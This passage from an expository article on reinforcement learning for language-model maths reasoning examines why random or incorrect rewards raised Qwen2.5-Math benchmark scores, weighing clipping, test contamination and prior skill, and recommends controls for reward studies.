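Damage is estimated as β × s × u, where damage is the true reward lost compared with exact training, s is the chance that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps that produced any update. The constant β was 1.81 for lenient checkers and 0.77 for strict ones. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.6, the damage would be 0.22 with a lenient checker and 0.09 with a strict one.

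The researchers fitted these constants after the runs had finished, and the values did not reproduce on a second software implementation. The lenient checker still did harm in all ten reruns there, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Lenient errors again looked worse, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference is unknown.

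They advise measuring s before training and using a reward that penalises unnecessary material, which a sum of step scores does not do. It is less clear whether lenient errors are always worse in maths. Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful on programming problems, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Mitsuhashi and others in which random false negatives did more damage on GSM8K. The two results may be compatible, since GSM8K is easy for many current models and, under Rad and colleagues' equation, false negatives do more harm on easy problems.

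## Experiments with rewards unrelated to correctness

A model's score can rise during training even when the reward gives no information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for maths, with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| Reward | What earned 1 point | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
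| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | The same, but only on problems where that common answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any box with something in it | 13.8 |

Only the coin-flip reward is independent of the response. The format reward favours responses that finish with an answer. Rewarding matches with wrong reference answers does the same, because a response can match one only if the checker can extract an answer from it. Shao and colleagues also suggest that many of the wrong references were close to the right answer, so this reward may have favoured responses whose working was mostly sound.

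The researchers trained nine other models in the same way. Random rewards also improved the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but more slowly. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo 2 models, from Ai2, improved substantially only with correct rewards. The four Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

The gains from these rewards were also smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, or about three of the 30 problems, compared with 15.3 points for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards were clearly better, and the changes with the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

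### What a random reward does on average

A fair coin used as a checker has a J of zero, and the average GRPO update it produces is zero for any fixed set of responses, even if most of them are correct. In that case most of the rewarded responses are correct, but so are most of the penalised ones, and GRPO pushes down as hard as it pushes up. For four responses, coin flips of 1, 1, 0, 0 are as likely as 0, 0, 1, 1, and the two outcomes produce opposite updates.

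A single update is not zero, however, so the model still moves. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, worked out the size of these movements. For a group of G responses, the covariance of the update, which describes how widely it scatters and in which directions, is

Cov(g) = ((1 − 2^(1−G)) / G) × F

F depends on the model and the problem, so random rewards move different models in different directions. The movements can also change average behaviour, because equal pushes up and down needn't have equal effects. To second order, the expected change in a smooth measure of behaviour f is

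(η² / 2) × tr(H × Cov(g))

where η is the learning rate, H describes the curvature of f, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. The result can be positive or negative.

Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds, controls how often a model writes code, and the starting rate is 65%. Raising the log-odds by 0.5 gives a rate of 75.4%, and lowering them by 0.5 gives 53.0%. The average is 64.2%, slightly below the starting rate. A real model has billions of parameters, so this example can't predict what Qwen will do. But it shows that a zero average gradient doesn't rule out a gain or explain one, and that the remaining second-order effect may lower the rate instead of raising it.

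Shao and colleagues varied the chance of a random reward from 0.1% to 70%. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at every setting, after a period with no clear trend. With groups of 16, a 0.1% chance leaves about 98% of groups with no reward and therefore no update. A chance of zero changed nothing, as expected.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to invent the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had strengthened a useful habit from pretraining. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they name GRPO's clipping as the cause.

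Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. In a typical setting, once this ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to move it further out. Inside the range, random pushes cancel on average. Below 0.8, clipping removes the downward pushes and leaves the upward ones. Above 1.2, it does the reverse.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so the net push on that token is upward.

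The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards gave no robust improvement over 650 steps. But with other random seeds, some runs without clipping improved and others got worse. Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) and found that runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could decline. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

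That ratio isn't decisive. The ordinary part points in a random direction at each step, so its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the total from a steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps. A steady push 17 times smaller would catch up after about 300 steps, the length of the original runs. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

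Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat with two simpler training algorithms, but raised or lowered it considerably with Proximal Policy Optimization and GRPO. On a small choice problem without a language model, GRPO drifted towards options that were already likely. These results support the view that the algorithm matters, but they don't show that clipping is the cause.

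Writing more code also can't explain the whole gain. If every response had contained code and responses with code had stayed 60.9% accurate, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues raised the score by 15.0 points without training by making the model begin each response with a sentence about using Python. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to responses without Python, its gain disappeared. But the wrong-answer reward worked as well on MATH-500 under that restriction, so it must have strengthened something other than the use of code.

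### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues proposed that random rewards help Qwen recall answers it had memorised. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often the model completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
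| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and solved it. This is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500.

The evidence that memorisation caused the gains is weaker, so Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 new, randomly generated arithmetic problems and tested it on 300 others. They graded answers by how close they came to the true value. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding the opposite of correctness made performance collapse.

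The new problems differed from MATH-500 in difficulty as well as novelty. One five-step problem has the answer 8586.00036544592, which the model has to work out without a calculator. A random reward may have failed because the model had no memorised answers or because it was rarely close to solving such problems, so the experiment doesn't rule out model strength as an explanation, although Wu and colleagues say it does. Comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 avoids much of this problem, because the two contests have the same format and a similar standard, but the comparison relies on a few questions.

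*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for memorisation inside the network and traced the retrieval of answers to particular layers. For these tests, it treated questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This group would also include questions that the model had learned to solve, or whose answers it had merely learned to format, so the selection assumes part of the conclusion.

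Wu and colleagues found that apparent gains can have a simpler source, a low starting score. Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, which they had not seen in pretraining. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain only brought it back to the score it gets without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat ordinary prompting before anyone claims it improves reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompts that Shao and colleagues raised its score by adding meaningless placeholder text.

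### Strong models and easy problems

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a combined advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n) / G

Random rewards lose exactly this amount on average, which Chen and colleagues call the damage. In a group of 16 responses, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less, and its accuracy should fluctuate less during training.

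The formula explains stability better than improvement. The average loss equals the full benefit accurate rewards would have given, so correct responses get no net push, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetric, so a group with only 2 correct responses has the same damage of 1.75. Chen and colleagues add that a smaller share of strong models' damage comes from cases where wrongly rewarded responses outnumber wrongly penalised ones, but this doesn't explain what would raise accuracy.

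Their experiments fit the idea better than the formula does. With random rewards and no clipping, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer benefited when its training problems came from past AIME contests, which are much harder, but the distilled Llama and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model made early gains on them. These results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen2.5-Math, but they don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the distilled model's base and its teacher.

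*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also concluded that such effects don't require contamination. It separated models that had seen the test from models that were merely good at the task, and found that the effects depend on being good at the task.

### Gains on problems nobody had published

Mao and colleagues tested all of these explanations on arithmetic word problems that a program had generated. They used saved versions of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when Ai2 had begun to feed the model more task-focused data. They trained both versions on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination:

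| Who wrote the responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same material, so the quality of the rewarded responses can't be the whole explanation. Leaked answers are also an unlikely cause, because the problems were new. But the later version's training data included similar school maths problems, so it had already been trained in the skill.

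In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, no recorded score exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so training probably made it more reliably use a method it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that this could be as shallow as choosing better among possible answers.

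The best runs exaggerate the benefit of random rewards. In ordinary training on the same task, they raised the later version's accuracy by 26.8 points on average, but only because four of eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points for only three. Correct rewards were far more dependable, raising accuracy by 79.5 points on average at the end of pretraining, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

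All three explanations have some support, but none of them alone explains every result. Contamination probably accounts for part of the gain on MATH-500, and the training algorithm and the model's existing skills affect whether random updates improve scores.

### The comparisons a reward study needs

Training with correct rewards produced a 29.1-point gain, 7.7 points more than training with random rewards. If a study reported only the 29.1 points, readers would credit the checker with the whole gain. The 7.7-point difference isn't an exact measure of the checker's contribution, since the two kinds of training may improve the same problems in different ways. But if a new reward does no better than random rewards on the same model, the experiment has not shown that the new reward's information is useful. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a standard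 control. A format-only run would show how much the model gains just by finishing its answers properly.

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later model family, used random rewards to check for contamination. They improved none of its benchmarks, which the report took as a sign that the training data was clean. Lambert writes in his textbook that random rewards should raise scores only when the data has certain kinds of contamination, including old problems with new numbers. Mao and colleagues' gains on generated problems make a positive result harder to interpret. A negative result doesn't prove the data is clean either, because a contaminated model might fail to improve for other reasons.

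The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on either 100 maths problems or 10,000 varied user requests. According to Mao and colleagues' summary of the results, the maths prompts improved the model's scores, while the varied ones had little effect on its MATH score and lowered its AMC score. A random-reward control should therefore use the same prompts as the run it checks.

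The simplest benchmark to use is a set of problems written after the model's training data ended. For older problems, an easy way to check whether the model has seen them is to ask it to complete truncated questions. Generated problems are safer still, provided they are about as hard as the benchmark they replace. The starting score should come from the best ordinary prompt, and the study should report the average of several runs. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing the best of eight runs by their test scores can add up to three bits of information about the correct answers, when one bit is enough to choose between a good model and a useless one.

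The hardest gap to fill is the narrow range of models tested. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies they surveyed used a Qwen model, and they warn that contamination threatens every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Comparing two rewards on the same Qwen model is safer than measuring a gain over the untrained model, because both runs start with the same memorised problems and habits, but the result may not carry over to other model families. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on many problems, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. Tests on Qwen alone would have suggested that a very unreliable checker was good enough.
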